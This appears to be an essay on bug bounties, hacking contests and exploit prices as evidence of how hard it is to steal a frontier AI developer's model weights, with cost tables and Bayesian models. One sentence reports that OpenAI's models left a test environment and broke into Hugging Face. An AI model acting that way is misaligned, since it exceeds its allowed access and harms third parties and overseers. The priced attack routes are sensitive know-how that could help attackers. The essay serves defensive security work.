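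Different people often found the same flaws in AI products. Three entries against Anthropic's Claude Code succeeded, but each earned $20,000 instead of $40,000 because it used a flaw that somebody else had found first. On the second day, teams attacking Ollama and LiteLLM also lost part of their prizes because one of their flaws matched an earlier entry's, according to Childs. A state agency could probably also find the flaws that several teams find within weeks, and a reward is most likely to bring in reports of those same flaws.

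The contest paid $1,298,250 for 47 new flaws, or about $27,600 each, down from about $38,500 in 2025. The average fell partly because later winners against the same target get less. The second successful attack on NVIDIA's Container Toolkit earned $25,000, half as much as the first. The published results include no attempts against Hyper-V, KVM, any of the three container targets or Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for serving models in data centres.

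These targets only roughly resemble a leading developer's systems. People run LM Studio and Ollama mainly on their own computers, while a company such as OpenAI probably serves its models with software it wrote or heavily modified. The prizes for container and hypervisor flaws are more relevant, because those products protect many companies' servers.

In December 2025, the cloud security company Wiz ran ZeroDay.Cloud, a contest in London that targeted software closer to the data centre. It offered $4.5 million in prizes, ranging from $10,000 to $300,000, for flaws in open-source cloud and AI tools, according to CyberMaterial's *Zeroday Cloud Hacking Contest Offers $4.5M* (2025). It paid out $320,000, about 7 per cent of the pool, even though eleven of the thirteen attempts succeeded.

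Wiz's *Zero‑Days in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that nine of the eleven successful entries were against databases and earned $30,000 each. SecurityWeek had reported prizes of up to $100,000 for breaking into those databases without a login, so the winning attacks presumably required one. Another entry escaped from a Linux container and earned $40,000. Attempts against Ollama and vLLM, which many companies use to run open models, ran out of time. Wiz wrote that one of those two exploits would have given an attacker direct access to companies' private models.

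Contests can bring in flaws that real attackers use. *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that attackers later used the SharePoint flaws that contestants demonstrated at Pwn2Own Berlin in 2025. Those flaws count toward attacker coverage only for customers who had a working fix before the attackers reached them.

### The third-party problem

Suppliers make most of the products in these classes. If a researcher finds a flaw in a hypervisor or firewall that an AI developer uses, the developer can't fix it, and its bounty program may not pay for it. The supplier can fix it, but bases its reward on its own costs and its typical customer.

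NVIDIA's Container Toolkit illustrates the mismatch. Wiz researchers earned $30,000 at the 2025 contest for a flaw in it that seriously threatened AI cloud services, according to *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*, a post by Brownie2019 on a security forum. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes how Wiz used a single flaw in the toolkit to compromise more than ten cloud providers. The flaw gave access to every customer's models, secrets and source code at DigitalOcean's Paperspace, though Wiz couldn't reach other customers' data at Microsoft's Azure.

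The damage from a flaw like this depends on who uses the product and how well they have separated their systems, but the finder gets the same reward regardless. RAND cites a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, which is 2,600 times the $30,000 prize. Training cost is only a rough measure of what a theft would cost the developer, but a more exact figure would still be far larger than the prize.

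Suppose, with invented figures, that a flaw would cost a supplier $300,000 in lost sales and would cost one of its customers, an AI developer, $20 million. The supplier has no commercial reason to pay more than $300,000 for a report of the flaw. The developer would gain from paying far more, but the supplier's other customers, including rival AI developers, would then get the fix for free, so each customer would prefer that somebody else paid.

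Large cloud companies have partly solved this problem by supporting hacking contests. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, co-sponsored Pwn2Own Berlin in 2026, which let the organisers raise the prize for Firecracker, software that isolates programs on shared servers. AWS, Microsoft and Google Cloud were also partners in ZeroDay.Cloud, where most targets were open-source products that no single company is responsible for.

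Microsoft went further in *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025), promising to pay for any critical flaw with a "direct and demonstrable impact" on its online services, even if the flaw is in a supplier's or open-source code. By August 2026, the policy had brought in more than 300 additional reports and cost over $800,000, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. These totals include reports about Microsoft's own services that were previously out of scope. The average was around $2,700 per report, about a third of Microsoft's average for eligible reports, so probably few were as valuable as a hypervisor escape.

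An AI developer could copy this policy, but Microsoft promised an award where none existed, which wouldn't help when a supplier's existing reward is too low. Researchers also have to show that a supplier's flaw affects the service, and outsiders often don't know which products an AI developer uses internally. Publishing a list of those products would help researchers, but it would also help attackers. The developer could instead give the list to a few trusted researchers, or add money to the suppliers' own programs without explaining why.

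### The price of one route

Imagine a route to the weights that needs one exploit each for a staff device, an identity system, a virtual machine and a piece of model-serving software. Only the first and third have a published offensive price, so the total depends on these estimates:

- For the two unpriced links, an exploit costs between one and ten times the nearest reward. For the phone and browser products compared earlier, the ratio was between 1.5 and 14.
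- The hypervisor price is between Zerodium's $500,000 from 2019 and six times as much. Crowdfense's 2024 price for Chrome was six times Zerodium's price from January 2019. That multiple is probably too high for price growth alone, because Crowdfense's own top price for Chrome only doubled between 2019 and 2024, from $1.5 million to $3 million, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*.

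| Link | Offensive price | Basis | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff device (Chrome) | $2 million to $3 million | Published, 2024 | $250,000 |
| Identity system | $20,000 to $1.01 million | No published price; estimated | $20,000 to $101,000 |
| Virtual machine | $500,000 to $3 million | Low figure published, 2019; high figure estimated | $150,000 to $250,000 |
| Model-serving software | $40,000 to $400,000 | No published price; estimated | $40,000 |
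| **Total** | **$2.6 million to $7.4 million** | | **$460,000 to $641,000** |

The offensive total is 4 to 16 times the reward total. RAND's budgets for the top two attacker levels give a sense of scale.

| | Share of an OC4 budget ($10 million) | Share of an OC5 budget ($1 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Buying all four exploits | 26 to 74 per cent | 0.3 to 0.7 per cent |
| Matching all four rewards | 5 to 6 per cent | About 0.05 to 0.06 per cent |

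An OC5 operation could buy the whole route more than a hundred times. An OC4 operation could buy it once, but that would leave only $2.6 million to $7.4 million for a year's work by a hundred people, so it would probably look for something cheaper or use exploits that its agency already holds.

The total depends heavily on how the attacker gets in. If the attacker started with a Fortinet exploit at the forum price of $30,000 to $60,000 instead of a Chrome exploit, the total would fall to between $590,000 and $4.5 million. The low end is 6 per cent of an OC4 budget. None of the rewards described above covers the Fortinet flaw, so they would total only $210,000 to $391,000, all for the later links.

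The totals could also be wrong because of how exploits are sold. If finders accept half the prices above, the four exploits would cost a broker $1.3 million to $3.7 million. If resellers' margins double those prices, the final customer would pay $5.1 million to $14.8 million. The upper figure is more than an OC4 operation's entire budget. Developing the exploits in-house avoids the margins but takes skilled people's time.

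Fixing any one flaw breaks the route until the attacker replaces that exploit, so the defender can choose which flaw to buy. A $250,000 reward for the Chrome flaw would force the attacker to spend another $2 million to $3 million or find a different way in. A $40,000 reward for the model-serving flaw would cost the attacker an estimated $40,000 to $400,000. The cheaper fix may still protect the weights better if every route passes through the model-serving software, because the attacker couldn't avoid that software by starting from a different device.

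## When does an unclaimed reward show that breaking in is expensive?

A large unclaimed reward shows that an AI developer's systems are expensive to break into only if the right people are able and willing to claim it. Researchers who study the economics of security gave this inference a precise form, including that condition, more than twenty years ago. The condition is harder to meet for an AI developer's servers than for a phone.

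### Cost to break

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, defined a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. Cryptographers already estimated what an opponent would have to spend to break a cipher with the cheapest tools and the best known methods. Nobody can calculate such a figure for ordinary software, so Schechter proposed to measure it with rewards:

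1. A company offers a reward of *R* for every new vulnerability, and fixes each one that people report.
2. Anyone who could find another for less than *R* would make a profit by reporting it.
3. After a time, the reports stop.
4. So breaking in now costs at least *R*.

An unclaimed reward is supposed to set a lower limit on the cost of breaking in, just as the price of a working exploit sets an upper limit.

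Schechter's example of a lower limit was the reward of up to $200,000 that RSA, a cryptography company, offered to anyone who could break the keys used in its system. He thought the offer might have helped persuade the industry to adopt RSA's method.

Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, treated the scheme as an auction with one buyer and many sellers. The reward rises until somebody claims it, then returns to its starting level. A hunter who has found a flaw can wait for a higher reward, but may lose the whole reward if someone else reports it first. In one example, a reward that starts at $250 reaches $1,018 after 32 days without a report, and the company advertises the figure to customers.

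The rising reward makes the cost of the program fairly predictable. Each increase goes to whoever makes the next claim, so the total is at most

total payout = starting reward × number of flaws + rate of increase × length of the program

A developer that starts at $100,000, raises the reward by $10,000 a month and receives 15 valid reports in two years would pay at most $1.74 million. But hunters have a reason to delay reporting flaws while the reward rises, and an attacker may use the same flaws in the meantime.

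Ozment wrote that a product can safely protect information worth no more than the unclaimed reward. OpenAI's basic maximum of $100,000 is far too low by that standard, since RAND's figure for the cost of training GPT-4 is 780 times as high. Ozment added that criminals may struggle to turn stolen information into money, so a reward can attract them even when the information is worth more. A state that wants to run the model itself doesn't have that problem. Schechter noted that comparing an exploit's cost with the information's value doesn't work for an attacker who can reuse the exploit many times, as states do.

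Rewards are only one way to put a price on security. Böhme (2006), in *A Comparison of Market Approaches to Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, compared them with vulnerability brokers, insurance against cyberattacks, and exploit derivatives, contracts that pay out if a specified security event happens. If a contract pays $100 when somebody publishes an exploit for a product by December, and it trades at $15, traders think the chance is roughly 15 per cent. That price is informative even when nobody reports a flaw. But traders know little about an AI developer's internal network, and a contract can't pay out on a theft that nobody discovers. An insurer could inspect the network before setting a premium, but it wouldn't receive claims for undiscovered thefts either.

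### Who has to be able to claim the reward

An unclaimed reward of *R* implies that breaking in costs more than *R* only if people with the necessary skill know about the offer, are legally allowed to try, can reach the target, expect to be paid, and prefer *R* to what another buyer would pay. The table applies these conditions to three targets.

| Condition | RSA's challenge keys | iPhone | Weights on a developer's servers |
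|---|---|---|---|
| Know of the offer | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the developer publishes one |
| May lawfully try | Yes | Yes, on their own phone | Only within the program's rules |
| Can reach the target | Yes, the keys are public | Yes, they can buy one | Only the outermost systems |
| Expect to be paid | Yes, anyone can check an answer | Mostly | Depends on scope and on how the developer rates the flaw |
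| Prefer the reward | Not a spy agency | Often not | Unknown, since no broker lists a price |

The iPhone meets most of the conditions but often fails the last. Suppose someone can build a complete iPhone chain for $1 million. Selling it to Crowdfense at its listed price would bring a profit of $4 million to $6 million, while claiming Apple's $2 million award would bring $1 million. The award could therefore go unclaimed for years even though the chain costs only half that amount to build. Even RSA's offer would not have persuaded an intelligence agency that could break the keys to come forward, because secretly reading other people's messages was worth far more than $200,000.

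Doubts about payment weaken the inference in a way that is easy to calculate. A rational hunter compares the cost of searching with the payment they expect, so silence supports only

cost to break > reward × chance of being paid after succeeding

If hunters think they have an even chance of collecting a $100,000 reward and would otherwise get nothing, an unclaimed reward suggests that breaking in costs more than $50,000. Ozment likewise noted that the reward only approximates the cost to break, because it also has to cover the hunter's risks and transaction costs.

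A break-in at OpenAI in July 2026 shows that a reward can differ greatly from the real cost of breaking in. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes the intruders as researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India. According to the firm's own account, *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), they took over employees' ChatGPT accounts and used them to reach OpenAI's internal code less than 72 hours after their first discovery. They spent under $3,000 on AI tokens, according to Kanchwala's *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (2026).

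OpenAI's maximum reward was $100,000 at the time. Even if all three had worked all 72 hours at $200 an hour, their labor would have cost about $43,000. The team had also spent a few months studying AI companies beforehand, which adds something to that figure, and it reached source code rather than weights. Still, $100,000 would probably have been too high as a lower limit on the cost of getting into OpenAI's internal systems.

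The route began at OpenAI's help forum, which another company, Discourse, hosts. OpenAI's bounty rules excluded testing against the forum, so a hunter who followed them would never have tried this route, and we could have learned nothing about it from an absence of reports. OpenAI paid $6,500 and specified that the award was for the flaw on its own side. It confirmed a fix about 14 hours after receiving the report.

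### How much a quiet year should change an estimate

Even an imperfect program provides some evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives the amount. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody could break into a system within a given budget, say $1 million. If the system is breakable, the chance that the program receives a claim within the year is

chance of a claim = chance of a capable attempt × chance that it succeeds × chance that the finder reports it

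With chances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, that comes to 10.5 per cent. A breakable system would therefore produce a quiet year 89.5 per cent of the time. A system that nobody can break within the budget always produces one. After a year without a claim, the chance that the system is breakable is

(0.5 × 0.895) ÷ (0.5 × 0.895 + 0.5 × 1) = 47 per cent

The year of silence has lowered the estimate by three percentage points. The table shows how the result changes if the program improves.

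| Program | Capable attempt | Success | Report | Chance of a claim if breakable | Estimate after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 10.5 per cent | 47 per cent |
| Weak, but finders report more often | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 13.5 per cent | 46 per cent |
| Weak, but attempts succeed more often | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 14.7 per cent | 46 per cent |
| Weak, but more capable people try | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 31.5 per cent | 41 per cent |
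| Strong | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 56.7 per cent | 30 per cent |

The weak program provides weak evidence mainly because capable people are unlikely to try. If nothing else changed, it would take about seven and a half years without a claim to lower the estimate as far as one year without a claim in the strong program. In practice it would take longer, because whatever kept capable people away in the first year would probably keep them away in the next.

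The starting estimate matters just as much. A reviewer who starts at 90 per cent, perhaps because somebody broke in recently, would still be at 80 per cent after a year in which nobody claimed the strong program's reward.

An unclaimed bounty can provide evidence about attackers who resemble bounty hunters, but hardly any about the most capable states. RAND's OC5 attacker can spend up to $1 billion, while a bounty hunter works with a laptop and some AI tokens. If only a $1 billion operation could break into the system, a hunter's chance of success might be 0.02 instead of 0.7. A year without a claim in an otherwise strong program would then lower the estimate only from 50 per cent to 49.6.

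An unclaimed reward also becomes weaker evidence as attackers' tools improve. The UK's AI Security Institute tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. Kovacs (2026) reported in December, in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the institute's most difficult range. If hunters searched a system in 2025 and found nothing, people with 2026 models might still break in cheaply. Changes to the system also weaken the evidence, because earlier searches didn't cover the new code.

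### Rewards that make silence more informative

Apple's Target Flags, markers that prove how far an attack got, mainly reduce doubt about payment. Each flag corresponds to a level of control, such as reading and writing memory at will or running code, and each level has a reward, so a researcher can estimate the payment before starting. Apple confirms the award as soon as it has checked the flag and pays in an upcoming payment cycle, without waiting for a fix. OpenAI took more than five weeks to pay Hacktron, although it had fixed the flaw on the day of the report.

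Flags don't help researchers find a way in. Apple runs a separate program for that, which gives established researchers special iPhones and prioritizes the flaws they find with them.

Apple doesn't seem to treat the lack of any complete Gatekeeper bypass as strong evidence that Gatekeeper is secure. It offered $100,000 for one "to drive deeper research in this critical area".

Google's hypervisor challenge, kvmCTF, works like a capture-the-flag contest, in which a hacker proves success by retrieving a secret string from the target. Researchers book time on the test server, so Google can count failed attempts as well as successful ones. An unclaimed reward would be real evidence that breaking in is expensive if researchers had booked a thousand hours without an escape, but not if they had booked none. Without such a count, outsiders can easily misread an unclaimed prize. Pwn2Own Berlin's KVM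 prize, for example, went unclaimed in 2026, apparently because nobody tried for it.

Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026) describes a two-week challenge held in August by Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications. Outsiders could rent one of the compartments in which Vercel runs customers' AI-written code and try to break out of it. Vercel offered up to $50,000 per flaw from a $1 million pool, and reserved its highest tier for flaws that let one customer read or change another's data. Two weeks is much less time than it usually takes to develop an exploit, so such a challenge mostly attracts people who already know of a flaw or can find one quickly with AI. The $1 million limit also matters, because twenty top awards would exhaust it and leave nothing for the next finder.

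An AI developer couldn't safely invite strangers to copy its real weights, but it could store a decoy, a file of random numbers with the same size and protections, and pay anyone who sends back part of it and shows how they got it. The developer could check a claim by comparing the numbers with the decoy, which would leave little to dispute. Unlike a short secret string, a full-size decoy would also test whether an intruder could get such a large file out of the network unnoticed. Because no employee would have a reason to open the decoy, any attempt to read it could set off an alarm.

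What an unclaimed reward shows depends on where the developer puts the decoy. If the decoy is on a separate, simpler server, the unclaimed reward shows only that nobody broke into that server. But putting the decoy beside the real weights may leave a successful hunter one step away from them.

Paying for partial chains gives the developer information even when nobody completes the route. Suppose a route to the decoy has four steps. Ten hunters claim the reward for the first step, two of them go on to claim the second, and nobody claims the third. Only two hunters have then tried the third step, and if each had an even chance of breaking it, both would fail a quarter of the time. The developer could start six more people at that step, with the access that the second step gives. If all eight attempts were independent, with the same odds, they would all fail less than half a per cent of the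 time. People with similar training and tools tend to miss the same things, so the true figure would be higher.

An AI developer that wants to know where hunters get stuck therefore has a reason to pay more generously for the middle steps than Apple does.

An unclaimed reward is evidence about more systems if the developer also pays for flaws in its suppliers' systems. OpenAI had a fair reason to exclude the forum, since it can't give people permission to attack another company's servers, but it could have agreed rules with Discourse, which had its own bounty program on HackerOne. A developer that doesn't cover its suppliers' systems should describe a year without claims as evidence only about the systems that hunters were allowed to test.

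### Testers with inside access

A developer can also pay selected people for their time and let them start inside the network. OpenAI announced two such projects in November 2026. On 2 November, it said it was planning its next internal security sprint with Cathedral, a security firm whose researchers will use OpenAI's models to test the company's defences alongside its own teams. Four days later, it announced work with Hacktron on the connections between its systems and outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). Hacktron's researchers had previously entered through a supplier's forum, and OpenAI hired them to look for similar routes. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI had earlier hired another firm, SpecterOps, to run continuous simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems.

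OpenAI announced the Cathedral sprint while still planning it, so the announcement is evidence of planned work, not of security. The sprint's value as evidence will depend on how much access the testers get and how long they search.

Contracts raise all three chances in the Bayesian example. The attempt is certain because the developer has paid for it, inside access makes success more likely, and the contract requires testers to report what they find. If these chances are 1, 0.6 and 0.95, testing a breakable system would produce a finding 57 per cent of the time. A sprint that found nothing would lower the estimated chance that the system is breakable from 50 to 30 per cent, about as much as a year without findings in the strong bounty program.

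A developer that hires testers pays them even if they find nothing. Five people working 500 hours each at an assumed $250 an hour would cost $625,000. An unclaimed bounty costs the developer little more than the staff time to run the program.

*Navigating vulnerability markets and bug bounty programs* (Zrahia, 2024) compares bounties with security testing during software development and with government purchases of exploits. It rates bounties highest and notes how easy they are to join. That advantage matters less for an AI developer's internal network, which most bounty hunters can't reach. A developer could use a public bounty for the outer systems and hire testers for the inner ones.

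Testers with inside access are also a risk, because they learn the network's layout and weaknesses, which a foreign intelligence service would pay to know. Peter Williams had full access to Trenchant's secure network when he stole its exploits. The developer also chooses the testers, decides which systems they may access and can keep the results private. The developer can reduce the risk that its testers all miss the same flaws by rotating firms and AI models, since the HoF-Bench experiments found that different models miss different flaws.

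### Collusion, live systems and other risks

The larger the reward, the more reason employees have to create flaws. An engineer could leave a subtle mistake in the code, tell a friend where to look and split the money. Ozment criticised Schechter for largely ignoring this problem, and suggested contractual penalties and sting operations in which security officers pose as outside testers. He conceded that neither would remove the risk. Real attackers can also exploit a planted flaw until the friend reports it.

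A decoy would make this kind of fraud easier, because an employee who can read the storage system could copy some of the numbers. The developer should therefore pay only for a route that its own staff can repeat, and check who wrote or configured each part of the route.

Companies can also cheat. Ozment describes a company that falsely calls a report a duplicate to avoid paying, or has an accomplice report a known flaw so that a rising reward drops back to its starting level. He proposes that an independent third party check reports, rank their severity and hold the prize money in advance. This would also address a motive that matters more here, since a developer that wants to advertise an unclaimed reward gains from rejecting valid reports.

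Bug hunters could sell a flaw to an attacker after reporting it and before the company fixes it. Ozment proposes withholding part of the reward if attacks appear in that period. The danger is smaller when the flaw is on a developer's own servers, because the developer can fix it within hours.

Testing on live systems can interrupt a service or expose customers' data. It also gives attackers cover, because staff who notice strange activity may assume a bounty hunter is causing it. Hacktron's researchers limited their demonstration to a harmless proposed change in OpenAI's code and stopped about ten hours after they first got into the forum. AI agents may not stay within such limits. OpenAI's models, for example, left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

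A developer could avoid most of this by building a replica of its network for hunters to attack. But a replica can omit the mistakes that make the real network vulnerable. Hacktron got into OpenAI's systems through a connection to another company's forum, and a replica might well have left that connection out.

### What an outside reviewer should ask for

A reviewer who knows only that nobody has claimed a reward can't tell whether the system is strong or researchers ignored the bounty program. Four facts would help, and the developer already has most of them or could collect them.

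The most useful evidence is the number of hours that skilled people spent trying to break in, including those who failed. The reviewer should ask what access these people started with, which AI models they used, and how many of the hours came after the last major change to the system. Public bounties rarely record failed searches, so the developer may have to rely on booked sessions, contracts and surveys of bounty hunters.

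The reviewer should also compare the advertised maximum with the rewards actually paid, because bug hunters learn from one another what a program pays. A developer that offers $100,000 but has never paid more than $10,000 should not use $100,000 as a lower limit on the cost of breaking in, unless it can show that nobody reported anything worth more than $10,000.

The hardest valid finding shows how far capable people got. If the year's best report describes a flaw that took months of work and gave access to an inner system, strong hunters were searching, and their failure to go further is some evidence that doing so is hard. If it describes a routine flaw in a public website, there are probably no reports about the inner systems because nobody reached them.

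Finally, the reviewer should read the reports that the developer rejected, with the reason for each rejection. Some will be worthless, but a report can be out of scope and still describe a successful attack. If OpenAI had rejected Hacktron's report because the attack's starting point was out of scope, it could truthfully have told a reviewer that it had accepted no reports of a way into its internal code.
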